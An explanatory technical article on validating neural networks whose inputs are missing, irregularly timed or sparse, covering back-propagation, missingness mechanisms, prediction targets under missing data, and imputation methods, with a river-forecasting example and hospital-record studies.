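# Validating Neural Networks When Their Input Data Are Sparse, Irregular or Missing

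## Incomplete inputs and how a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers that describe a case and returns a prediction. For example, it might use a patient's test results to predict the probability of a complication, or an hour of weather readings to predict tomorrow's river level. Validating a network means estimating how large its errors will be on new cases before anyone relies on it. The standard methods assume that every case has all its inputs and that new cases resemble the old ones. Records from sensors, hospitals and surveys often violate both assumptions.

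People use the words incomplete, sparse and irregular inconsistently for such records, and the words cover three conditions. A *missing value* is a blank where there should be a number, such as the empty cell in an hourly rainfall table when a gauge loses its radio link at three o'clock. *Irregular measurement times* are unevenly spaced, even if no values are missing. For example, a nurse may take a patient's blood at 8:00, again at 9:30, and then not until the following evening, with every result on file. *Sparse coverage* means that a region, group or period has few cases, even though every row may be complete and the measurements regularly spaced. A hospital database with ten thousand adults and six infants has sparse coverage of infants.

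Missing values and uneven timing can occur separately in real data. *BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting irregular series, measures both in eleven datasets. The missing rate is the share of blank entries. Sampling irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between readings divided by the mean interval, so it is zero when readings are evenly spaced. A set of network traffic records has a missing rate of 0.000 and an irregularity of 0.637. Air-quality readings from the United States have a missing rate of 0.708 and an irregularity of 0.057, which means that most entries are blank but the timing is nearly regular. Intensive-care records are high on both measures (0.856 and 0.640). Yan and colleagues also count missing values as one form of irregularity, and they call the intensive-care data highly sparse although the set holds 12,000 patients.

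As the number of input variables grows, a fixed number of training cases quickly becomes too small to cover the input space. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard illustration, in which 100 evenly spaced points cover a line of length one at a spacing of 0.01, but a five-dimensional cube needs 10^10 points for the same spacing. A million training cases would occupy at most one in ten thousand of those points. Real inputs tend to be correlated and so fill much less than the whole cube, which makes the problem less severe, but even a large dataset can have almost no cases in the region where a prediction is needed.

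### How training sets the weights

Take an invented forecaster that predicts the level of a river at a town, Y, from local rainfall, X1, and the reading of a gauge upstream, X2. Both inputs are on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rain also feeds the river upstream, so the two have a correlation of 0.6. The level obeys

Y = X1 + 2·X2 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the inputs. All the variables follow normal distributions, jointly. The forecaster's builder does not know this rule and has only past cases to go on.

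A *feedforward network* passes the inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant called a *bias*, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and write a whole layer as σ(Wa + b), where a is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. Layers between the input and output are *hidden*. Even their small teaching example, with two inputs, hidden layers of two and three units, and two outputs, has 23 weights and biases.

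Training looks for weights that make the predictions close to the known outcomes. A *loss* measures the miss on one case; for a forecast ŷ of a level y a common choice is C = ½(ŷ − y)². The derivative of C with respect to a weight tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, so the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × derivative,

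where η, the learning rate, is a small number. In the stochastic gradient method the program picks one training case at random, takes this step, and repeats.

*Back-propagation* is an efficient way to compute all the derivatives. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between actual and desired outputs, and engineers still often call a feedforward network trained this way a back-propagation network. It uses the chain rule of calculus. The program first runs the case forward and stores every intermediate number, then works backwards from the error at the output. To find a unit's share of the error, the program takes the share of each unit it feeds, multiplies each share by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the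 slope of the unit's own curve. The derivative for a weight is the receiving unit's share times the number fed into that weight.

A network with one hidden unit is small enough to compute by hand. The hidden unit computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and h = σ(z), and the output is ŷ = v·h + c. σ is not applied to the output because river levels are not confined between 0 and 1. The starting values are w1 = w2 = 0.5, b = −1.5, v = 2 and c = 0, and the example case has x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and y = 5.

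- Forward: z = 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0, so h = 0.5 and ŷ = 1. The loss is ½ × 4² = 8.
- Backward: the output's share is ŷ − y = −4. That gives −4 × 0.5 = −2 for v and −4 for c. The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, so the hidden unit's share is −4 × 2 × 0.25 = −2, which gives −2 for w1, −4 for w2 and −2 for b.
- Step, with η = 0.05: v = 2.1, c = 0.2, w1 = 0.6, w2 = 0.7, b = −1.4.

The same case now gives ŷ ≈ 1.56 and a loss of about 5.93. The weight on the gauge changed twice as much as the weight on rainfall because the gauge's input was twice as large. Real training repeats this step many times. Higham and Higham took a million steps to fit ten points, and they point out that training is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

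If the gauge reading is blank, the sum z contains 0.5 times an unknown, so z has no value, and neither do h, ŷ or the loss. Software usually stores a blank as "not a number", and any sum or product that includes one is also not a number, even when the weight is zero. The gradients computed in the backward pass are therefore undefined too. If the program updates the network anyway, all five constants become undefined, and from then on the network fails on complete cases as well. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) explain in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that the problem arises because gradient-based methods need inputs that can be added and scaled, which is not possible with a list that mixes real numbers and blanks.

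When a value is missing, someone has to decide what the network receives in its place, such as an estimate (*imputation*). Uneven timing is also a problem because an ordinary network expects a fixed number of inputs in fixed positions, which is partly why researchers have built continuous-time networks. Sparse coverage is in one way the most dangerous of the three problems because it produces no error. The network returns a number for any complete input, however far that input lies from all the training cases.

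### The mask, and why values go missing

The *mask* M has one entry for each input, which is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. In an example from Josse and colleagues, the values (1.1, 2.3, −3.1, 8, 5.27) with the mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) become (1.1, blank, −3.1, 8, blank). For the river, (0, 1) means that the rainfall value is present and the gauge reading is missing. Many papers on time series, including the one by Yan and colleagues, use the opposite convention, with 1 for an observed value, so anyone who combines code from two sources should check which convention each one uses.

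The *missingness mechanism* is the process that determines which values go unrecorded. Statisticians sort these mechanisms into three classes, using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Here x denotes the full inputs, y the outcome, and x_obs the part of x that a mask m leaves visible.

Data are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when the probability of a given mask does not depend on the values: P(M = m | x, y) = P(M = m). For example, the gauge's radio drops out occasionally, and equally often in all weather.

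Data are **missing at random (MAR)** when P(M = m | x, y) = P(M = m | x_obs, y), meaning that the probability of a gap may depend only on recorded values. For example, an operator switches the gauge off to protect it whenever the recorded rainfall passes a limit. The name often misleads people at first, because gaps like these are systematic.

Data are **missing not at random (MNAR)** when the chance that a value is missing depends on the unseen values, even after accounting for the observed ones. For example, if high water tears an upstream gauge from its mounting, the reading is missing because the water was high.

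Josse and colleagues also illustrate the difference between MAR and MNAR with a survey of age and income. Missing incomes are MAR if age is recorded and older people are less willing to state their income, but MNAR if rich people are less willing to state it.

The outcome y is one of the observed values in the MAR formula because training data normally include it. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) write the condition separately for cases with and without a recorded outcome. When y is unrecorded, the mask must not depend on it either. Authors also define MAR with different strengths. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin's definition concerned only the data actually obtained, while several later writers cited him for a stronger condition on all the data that might have arisen.

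*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's version of missing at random (MAR) as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the missingness mechanism and still draw correct inferences, but also as untestable. In the river example, the data alone can't show whether a gauge was switched off to protect it or damaged by a flood, because the readings needed to tell the two apart are missing. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of how the equipment works.

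The scheme also does not describe which inputs go missing together, a limitation that *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) stresses. Suppose rainfall and gauge readings are each missing in 10% of hours, whatever the weather. If they fail independently, both are missing in 1% of hours. If they share one power supply that causes every failure, both are missing in 10%. Both cases satisfy the MCAR formula above, but the forecaster has neither input ten times as often in the second case.

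### Risk and the three sets of cases

The *risk* of a model is its expected loss, that is, its average loss over all the cases the world might supply, each weighted by its probability:

R(f) = E[loss(f(visible inputs, M), Y)].

The probabilities come from the *training distribution*, the joint distribution of inputs, outcomes and masks from which the training cases were drawn. Nobody knows it in full, so training minimises the average loss on a finite sample instead.

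That average overstates how well the model performs, because a flexible network can fit the accidental noise in its training cases and do badly on others, which is called *overfitting*. Builders therefore divide their data. They use the *training set* to adjust the weights. They don't use the *validation set* for this, but they monitor the loss on it, and Higham and Higham suggest stopping training when that loss no longer improves. Since the validation set has then influenced the choice of model, its loss is also a little too low, and a fair estimate of risk needs a *test set* that had no influence on the model. Yan and colleagues divide their data 6:2:2. In medical statistics, "validation" often means the final assessment, and Catoire and colleagues use the word in this sense when they distinguish gaps in the data at development, validation and *deployment*, the use of the finished model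 on new cases.

A test set estimates the risk at deployment only if the test data and the deployment data follow the same distribution. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different distribution, such as readings from another river, or from the same river after engineers have built a dam. Sparse coverage is a separate problem, since a fifty-year flood can belong to the training distribution and still be absent from a ten-year record. The masks can change as well. Josse and colleagues imagine a study whose findings lead practitioners to measure certain variables systematically, which changes the pattern of gaps even if the patients are the same.

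### What a gap costs a perfect model

For squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same visible inputs and the same mask, E[Y | x_obs, M = m]. Josse and colleagues note that this can require a separate predictor for each mask, up to 2^d for d inputs. The river example has two inputs and so four masks. We assume that the gaps are MCAR, so the mask carries no information, and that the forecaster knows the true rule.

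With both inputs, the best forecast is X1 + 2·X2. Only the noise remains, and the error variance is 1.

When the rainfall value X1 is missing, it can still be estimated from the gauge reading X2. For standardised normal variables with correlation 0.6, the average of X1 given X2 is 0.6·X2, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The best forecast is then 0.6·X2 + 2·X2 = 2.6·X2, with error variance 0.64 + 1 = 1.64.

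Without the gauge, the same reasoning gives X1 + 2 × 0.6·X1 = 2.2·X1. The level changes by 2 for each unit of the gauge, and variance scales with the square of that factor, so the error variance is 4 × 0.64 + 1 = 3.56.

With neither input, the forecaster can only predict the average of Y, which is 0. Its error variance is then the full variance of Y, 8.4. The two inputs contribute 1 + 4 = 5, their correlation adds 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the noise adds 1.

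| Mask (rainfall, gauge) | Best forecast | Error variance | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | X1 + 2·X2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 2.6·X2 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| (0, 1) | 2.2·X1 | 3.56 | 1.89 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 8.4 | 2.90 |

A larger network or longer training cannot reduce the error below these figures, because the input doesn't contain the information needed. If a forecaster has a risk of 1 on complete test cases, its risk at a site where the gauge is down half the time will be at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.56 = 2.28, even if the forecaster itself has no fault. A missing input raises the error less when the remaining inputs predict it well. Had the correlation been 0.9, losing the gauge would have raised the error variance only to 4 × 0.19 + 1 = 1.76.

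These numbers also depend on the missingness mechanism. If the operator switches the gauge off based only on recorded rainfall, the data are MAR, 2.2·X1 remains the best forecast, and its error variance remains 3.56. If the gauge instead fails exactly when its reading would exceed 2, then at a rainfall of 1 the formula still gives a level of 2.2, but the true level in the hours when the gauge fails averages more than 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

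## Recording which inputs go missing, why, and what the model should predict

The best forecast for a case with a missing value can depend on why the value is missing, so the builder needs to know the causes before choosing how to handle missing values. The first task is to list the gaps.

### An inventory of the gaps

The inventory lists, for each input, how often it is missing, how long the gaps last, what causes them, and whether that cause could change. It should report separate missing rates for development, validation and deployment, since these often differ. People who prepare training data can fill a blank from an archive or delete the incomplete case, but neither is possible when a forecast is due in ten minutes. The rates should therefore be based on the data available at the moment of prediction. A blood result that comes back tomorrow counts as missing for a prediction made tonight,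 even if the archive later shows it under today's date.

For the river, with invented rates, the inventory might look like this:

| | Rainfall | Upstream gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at development | 2% | 0% (the builder deleted hours without a reading) |
| Missing at validation | 2% | 0% (same reason) |
| Missing at deployment | 2% | 50% |
| Typical gap | One hour | Several days |
| Cause | The logger restarts | Weak radio signal and slow repairs |
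| Could the cause change? | Unlikely | Yes, if the operator installs a better antenna |

A test on these data would leave out every hour without a gauge reading and so understate the risk at deployment.

The length of the gaps matters as well as the share of readings that are missing. A gauge that misses 10% of the hours in a year misses 876 of them. If these are single hours scattered over the year, the forecaster nearly always has a reading from an hour or two earlier. But if they form one outage, the forecaster has no readings for 36 days, which could include the flood season.

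Missing rates can vary widely within one dataset. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 39 blood measurements from 3,905 patients. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was present in 86% of the time steps, but counts of the separate types of white blood cell were present in only about 12%. Across all 39 measurements, 43.1% of the entries had a value. The researchers had removed 279 patients with a quarter or less of their values on record, so these figures describe the better-measured patients. An inventory should note such exclusions, because a hospital that uses the model will also have patients with few tests.

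A builder can use the classification of causes in *Time-IMM* (2025), a collection of nine irregular datasets for forecasting. *Trigger-based* irregularity arises when events prompt the readings. A political crisis creates an entry in a database of world events, a monitoring system samples faster when activity rises, or a doctor decides to check a patient's blood pressure. *Constraint-based* irregularity comes from limits on when measurement is possible or worthwhile. Stock exchanges produce prices only during trading hours, a computing cluster logs its machines only while they run jobs, and students' phones record less while the students sleep. *Artifact-based* irregularity comes from faults in a process that was meant to be regular, such as clinics failing to send in their weekly influenza reports, logging delays, or air-quality sensors running on different clocks.

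The builder has to ask people who know the equipment or the ward why inputs go missing, because the cause can't be identified from summary statistics. *Time-IMM* includes two entropy scores, which measure how evenly the records are spread over the variables and over time, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The world-events data score 1 and 0.9964, and the stock-market data score 1 and 0.9969. These scores are almost identical, even though events trigger the world-events records and opening hours constrain the stock-market records.

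These groups also do not correspond to MCAR, MAR and MNAR. A random radio dropout and a flood that tears a gauge from its mounting both leave gaps that are artifacts, but the first gap is MCAR and the second is MNAR. Trigger-based gaps deserve the most suspicion because the trigger is often related to the outcome.

Some causes of missing inputs are specific to one site. In *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, a study of intensive-care patients with sepsis, 379 of the 394 exclusions from the local hospital's data were due to tests that were systematically unmeasured there, plausibly because of doctors' ordering habits. Another hospital may well have different habits, so the inventory should record which site each rate comes from.

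### Two different prediction targets

Once some inputs can be missing, "the probability of the outcome given the available information" has two possible meanings. Catoire and colleagues call them the missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional targets:

- unconditional: P(Y | x_obs), which uses only the observed values;
- conditional: P(Y | x_obs, M = m), which uses the observed values and the mask.

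One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from a patient's use of anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say which drugs they take, so severe injury is more likely when the answer is missing than when it is recorded.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a brain injury, and that 30 of them take anticoagulants, as do 90 of the other 900. Suppose also that 40% of the injured patients and 90% of the others can answer the question, regardless of which drugs they take. The hospital then has answers from 40 injured patients, 12 of whom take anticoagulants, and from 810 others, 81 of whom take them.

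| Record | Conditional probability of injury | Unconditional probability of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Takes anticoagulants | 12 of 93 = 13% | 30 of 120 = 25% |
| Does not take them | 28 of 757 = 4% | 70 of 880 = 8% |
| No answer | 60 of 150 = 40% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |

The conditional column gives the rate among patients with the same record. The unconditional column gives the rate among all patients with the same drug use, including those who could not answer, and its last row is the rate among all 1,000 patients. Each column is correct for its own target, but a model can match at most one.

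The two targets are the same when P(Y | x_obs, M = m) = P(Y | x_obs) for every mask that occurs. When this condition fails, there is *informative missingness*, which means that knowing which values are missing gives information about the outcome that the observed values don't. If the model will only receive complete cases, the condition only has to hold for the complete mask. For example, if a river gauge fails whenever its reading would exceed 2, this weaker condition holds but the full one does not. When both readings are present, the forecast is X1 + 2·X2 under either target. When the gauge reading is missing and rainfall is 1, the unconditional forecast is 2.2, but the conditional forecast is about 5.6 because the missing readings average about 2.32 in those hours.

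Missingness can be MAR and still be informative. In the table, the ability to answer depends only on the injury, which the training data record, so the missing answers are MAR. Yet a missing answer raises the probability of injury from 10% to 40%.

### When a model can learn each target

The conditional target can be learned under any missingness mechanism for the inputs. Every training case comes with its mask, so the cases that share a mask show how the outcome relates to the visible values. *Missing Data and Prediction* (Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, 2017) applies this idea by fitting a separate model for each mask. This is hard in practice for rare masks, which have few training cases.

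Estimating the unconditional target usually requires an assumption. The table's figure of 25% is based on all 120 patients who take anticoagulants, including 27 whose drug use was not recorded. An analyst who has only the records can recover it by assuming that drug use is as common among the injured patients who could not answer as among those who could (12 of 40), and likewise for the uninjured. In general, the assumption is that the mask does not depend on the missing inputs once the observed inputs and the outcome are known. If half of the 60 injured patients who could not answer had taken the drugs, instead of 30%, the records would be the same but the unconditional probability would be 42 of 132, or 32%. If outcomes are missing too, further assumptions are needed about how they go missing.

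Catoire and colleagues simulated five missingness mechanisms, with one input missing in up to 70% of cases. Where the conditional and unconditional targets differed, the best possible conditional prediction had the smaller error. Linear models that used the mask came close to the conditional optimum under all five mechanisms. Multiple imputation without the mask, which fills each gap with several plausible values and combines the results, came close to the unconditional optimum under three of them. Under the other two, which were MNAR, it came close to neither optimum. The researchers checked the theory in a simple setting and did not test neural networks or a change of mechanism.

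### Evidence from hospital records

Informative missingness is common in medicine because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Having the test ordered was associated with lower survival for 211 of these tests and higher survival for 22, including some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

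For 118 of 174 tests in the same records, the timing of the order also predicted survival better than the result did. For example, patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, while those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm had a rate of 93.0%. Doctors seldom order tests at 4 am unless the patient is ill. The models used one kind of test at a time, so the comparison does not measure how much the timing would add to a full set of results.

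A later study with many inputs found that the pattern of measurement added little to the measured values. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted death within the next 12 hours for intensive-care patients, using records from 2001 to 2012. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that used only how often staff had taken each measurement, and how many hours had no reading, reached 0.76. A model that used the measured values reached 0.85, and one that used both reached 0.86. The measurement pattern contains a lot of information, but most of it overlaps with the values. The overlap may be partly an artifact, since Shi and colleagues filled gaps with the median, and a flexible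 model can sometimes recognise such a frequently repeated value as a filled gap.

The direction of the effect is hard to guess in advance. Catoire and colleagues also analysed 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, and suggest that staff may skip measuring blood oxygen when a patient looks stable. But in their data, the oxygen variable was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others, so 40% of the patients without this value had severe injuries, against 18% of those with it. For clotting disorders, the missing rates were nearly equal, at 17.0% and 15.1%. With little extra work, a builder can add this comparison to the inventory by calculating each missing rate separately for each outcome.

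The Bordeaux data are weak evidence that using the mask improves predictions. The researchers evaluated their models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Separate models for each mask scored 0.165, multiple imputation scored 0.228, and multiple imputation with the mask added as an input scored 0.299. The two methods that used the mask therefore had the best and worst scores. Predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for everyone would have scored about 0.170, slightly worse than the separate models but better than the other two methods.

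### Choosing between the targets

An invented example shows the main risk of the conditional target. Doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, in 300 of 1,000 patients. Of these 300, 60 die, as do 14 of the other 700. A model that uses only the mask predicts a risk of 20% for patients with a lactate test and 2% for the rest, which gives the correct total of 74 deaths. Its Brier score is 0.062, better than the 0.069 from predicting 7.4% for everyone.

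A second hospital has the same kinds of patients but measures lactate in all of them, so the model gives everyone a risk of 20%. It predicts 200 deaths, but only 74 occur. Its Brier score rises to 0.084, which is worse than that of a model that ignores the mask. Adding the lactate values as an input would reduce the error but might not remove it. The model would have learned the risk associated with a normal result from patients whose doctors already suspected something, while most of the second hospital's normal results come from patients nobody was worried about.

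If the missingness mechanism stays the same, the conditional target is the better choice. Its lowest achievable risk is never higher than that of the unconditional target, it needs no assumption about unseen values, and a builder can check it directly on test cases with the same masks.

The unconditional target is safer when the mechanism is likely to change. A model that has learned this target is unaffected by *missingness shift*, a change in the mechanism between development and use, as long as the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Such a model also depends less on staff habits that have no medical justification. Shi and colleagues found that, after adjustment for severity of illness, White patients had an average of 11.7 temperature readings in their first 24 hours, compared with 9.65 for Black patients. This difference could affect the predictions of a model that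 uses the number of readings.

The last row of the inventory is therefore the most useful one for this decision. If the gaps come from equipment that nobody plans to replace, the builder can use the mask. If a new protocol will soon make a test routine, the builder should aim for the unconditional target or plan to retrain on data from after the change. Catoire and colleagues advise choosing the target before designing the model. Withholding the mask does not by itself give the unconditional target, because a network trained with zeros in place of blanks can learn to treat a zero as a missing value.

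### Why the data cannot separate MAR from MNAR

A builder who chooses the conditional target and expects the missingness mechanism to stay the same does not need to know whether the gaps are MAR or MNAR. The distinction can be decisive for the unconditional target, but the records cannot show which applies. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

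The proof writes the fitted probability of a case as a product of three factors:

P(mask) × P(observed values | mask) × P(missing values | observed values, mask).

The data contain information about the first two factors. The third describes values that nobody recorded, so it comes entirely from the model's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with P(missing values | observed values), computed from the same fitted model without conditioning on the mask. The new model is MAR because, given the observed values, the missing values no longer depend on the mask. The two models differ only in what they imply about the missing values. They fit the observed data equally well because the third factor sums to 1 over all possible missing values and so drops out of the probability of the observed data.

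Data can still rule out MCAR. *Prognostic Value of the Total Bilirubin‐to‐Albumin Ratio in Critically Ill Patients* compares patients who had both bilirubin and albumin measured with patients who lacked at least one of these measurements. The first group was sicker and died more often, so the gaps were very unlikely to be completely random. The study's main association remained after multiple imputation, but standard multiple imputation assumes MAR, so an MNAR mechanism could still change the result.

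Researchers sometimes claim more than such comparisons can support. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, the odds that doctors ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on the seventh day after surgery were 6.06 times as high for patients who developed infections. The study treats this as support for an MNAR mechanism. The difference is good evidence that ordering is related to the outcome, but infections are recorded, and gaps that depend only on recorded infections are MAR. The data would be MNAR only if ordering depended on the unseen protein level itself, even among patients with the same recorded values.

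A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation under a range of assumptions about the missing values to see how much the answer changes. In the brain-injury example, the unconditional probability for a patient who takes anticoagulants was 25% under one assumption and 32% under another. The lowest possible value is 12 of 183 (7%), if all the uninjured patients whose drug use is unknown took the drugs and none of the injured ones did. The highest is 72 of 153 (47%), if the reverse is true. If the decision would be the same at 7% and 47%, it does not depend on the missingness mechanism. Otherwise the builder has to use medical knowledge to justify a narrower range.

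Molenberghs and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a survey from the month before Slovenia's vote on independence. They estimated the share of people who would turn out and vote yes, because the authorities counted staying at home as a no. This share was 0.694 if every unclear answer was treated as a no and 0.904 if every one was treated as a yes. Nine models with different assumptions about the missing answers gave estimates from 0.741 to 0.892, and the actual result was 0.885. An earlier analysis of only the complete answers had given 0.928, which is above the maximum possible, 0.904. It had discarded people who said no to one question and "don't know" to the other, although a single no was enough to count them as a no.

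Four of the nine models matched the observed answers perfectly, and the MAR counterparts of all four gave 0.892. Molenberghs and colleagues see this as a reason to make MAR the main analysis. The estimate was close to the referendum result, but one survey is weak evidence for a general rule, and most model builders will never have such a result to check against.

When the plausible range is too wide for a decision, the most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing values. The first hospital could measure lactate in a random 70 of the 700 patients whose doctors did not order the test. If their results differ from those of tested patients with similar records and the same outcome, the gaps are not MAR, and the hospital can estimate the difference from the new measurements.

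## Filling in missing values before prediction

The choice of imputer, the method that fills in missing values, can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the builder trained the model.

Suppose the river forecaster was trained only on complete hours and has learned the true rule, X1 + 2·X2. The gauge then fails, and the gaps are MCAR. If the program fills each gap with the gauge's mean, 0, the forecast is X1. The error is 2·X2 plus the noise, with variance 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. If the program instead uses the average gauge reading at the current rainfall, 0.6·X1, the forecast is 2.2·X1, which is the best possible without the gauge. The error variance is then 3.56.

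### How the main imputers work

*Mean imputation* fills every blank with the average of that input's recorded values in the training set. It ignores the other inputs, so a missing gauge reading gets the same value in a drought as in a storm. It also pulls correlations towards zero. With half the gauge readings replaced by their average, 0, the correlation between rainfall and gauge falls from 0.6 to 0.42. Statisticians have long criticised the method for such distortions, but Josse and colleagues point out that a forecaster needs accurate predictions, not accurate correlations.

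*Nearest-neighbour imputation* fills in a missing input from similar past cases. The program measures the distance between the new case and each training case on the inputs they share, picks the k closest cases that have the missing input on record, and averages their values for that input. If the three past hours with the most similar rainfall had gauge readings of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the program fills in 0.6. With many inputs and few cases, even the closest neighbours may be far from the new case.

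*Chained equations*, best known from the software package MICE, predict each incomplete input from all the others:

1. Fill every blank with a rough value, such as the mean.
2. Take one incomplete input and fit a regression that predicts it from the other inputs, using the cases where it was recorded.
3. Replace its filled values with the regression's predictions.
4. Do the same for the next incomplete input, and repeat the whole round until the filled values settle.

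*missForest* follows the same rounds but replaces each regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It can therefore capture curved relationships between inputs, but it needs more computation.

The *Gaussian conditional mean* treats the inputs as jointly normal. The program estimates their means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, then fills all the blanks in a case at once:

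filled values = μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs · (Σ_obs,obs)⁻¹ · (x_obs − μ_obs),

where "mis" and "obs" mark the missing and observed inputs. For the river, this is 0 + 0.6 × 1 × (x1 − 0) = 0.6·x1. The program can estimate each covariance from the cases that have both inputs. Alternatively, it can use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating what is missing and updating μ and Σ.

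*Multiple imputation* fills in each missing value several times with random draws from its plausible values, runs the model on each completed version, and averages the predictions. This matters when the outcome is a curved function of the input. In an example from Josse and colleagues, the only input, X, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X² plus noise. When X is missing, filling in its mean of 1/2 gives a prediction of 1/4, but the average of X² is 1/3. Averaging the predictions over many draws gives the correct 1/3. Josse and colleagues proved that, if the gaps depend only on inputs that are always observed, this procedure turns a perfect model for complete cases into a perfect model for incomplete ones. The proof assumes draws from the true distribution of the missing values and, in effect, an unlimited number of them.

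Averaging more random draws reduces the error. In the river example, averaging K draws adds 2.56/K to the error variance of 3.56. A single draw therefore gives 6.12, which is worse than filling in the mean, while twenty draws give 3.69. Because the river rule is linear, filling in the conditional mean gives 3.56 without any draws.

Statisticians usually advise including the outcome in the imputation model, because it carries information about the missing inputs. But the outcome is not known at the time of prediction. Using it to fill in the training cases would therefore teach the network to rely on filled-in values that are more accurate than those it will receive for new cases.

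### Imputers for time series

*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) lists what an imputer for time series should account for: each variable's correlation with its own past, trends and seasonal patterns, and the delayed effects of one variable on another. The simplest methods use only nearby readings of the same variable. *Linear interpolation* draws a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap. A live forecaster often cannot use it, because the reading after the gap has not arrived yet. *Carrying the last value forward* repeats the last reading before the gap, so it needs only past data.

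Carrying the last reading forward works well for short gaps but badly for long ones. Suppose that gauge readings have a variance of 1, that readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.95, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. The error variance of the carried value after h hours is then 2 × (1 − 0.95^h). This is 0.10 after one hour and 1.95 after three days. Filling in the mean gives an error variance of 1, so it is more accurate from the fourteenth hour onward.

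Neural imputers learn such patterns from data. BRITS, from 2018, is a *recurrent network*, which processes a series one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step it predicts the current readings from the hidden state and uses the prediction wherever a reading is missing. It shrinks the hidden state after long gaps so old information counts for less. It processes the series in both directions and averages the two results.

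SAITS (2023) uses *attention* to estimate each missing value from a weighted combination of the other time steps, with weights that the network computes from the data. Training hides some recorded values and adjusts the network both to recover them and to reproduce the visible ones.

CSDI, from 2021, is a *diffusion model*. During training, it hides some recorded values and adds random noise to them, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the visible readings. To fill a real gap, CSDI starts with pure noise in place of the missing values and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. Each run produces a different plausible series, so CSDI can supply the draws for multiple imputation.

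### What each imputer assumes, and whether it can fill a single new case

| Imputer | Gaps for which the filled values are right on average | Can it fill one new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | MCAR | Yes, from the stored means |
| Nearest neighbours | MAR, if the comparison includes the inputs that drive the gaps | Yes, if the program keeps the training cases |
| Chained equations, missForest | MAR, if the regressions or forests fit well | Depends on the software |
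| Gaussian conditional mean | MCAR with pairwise covariances, MAR with EM | Yes, from the stored μ and Σ |
| Multiple imputation | Usually MAR | Depends on the method that makes the draws |
| Linear interpolation | Short gaps unrelated to what happens inside them | Only after the next reading arrives |
| BRITS, SAITS, CSDI | Gaps similar to those hidden in training | Yes, given a window of readings |

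The standard forms of these methods do not correct for MNAR gaps. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) reports that it is generally accepted that chained equations can handle MAR data, whereas researchers usually design flexible models of the joint distribution for MCAR data.

Sources disagree about whether chained equations (MICE) can fill in a new case without retraining. Yang, Suen and Chen (2025) write in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model* that they cannot. Josse and colleagues attribute the problem to the software, since many packages return a completed table without storing the fitted equations. The Python library scikit-learn stores them, and its version can fill in a single case. A builder should check whether a package stores the equations before choosing it. Fitting a separate imputer on the new data is a poor substitute, and it is impossible when the new data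 come from one patient.

### Why almost any filled value permits the best prediction

Josse and colleagues proved that filling blanks with a constant can lead to optimal predictions if the network trains on filled cases instead of complete ones. Their proof requires that the gaps depend only on inputs that are always present and that the learner is *universally consistent*, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow, whatever their distribution.

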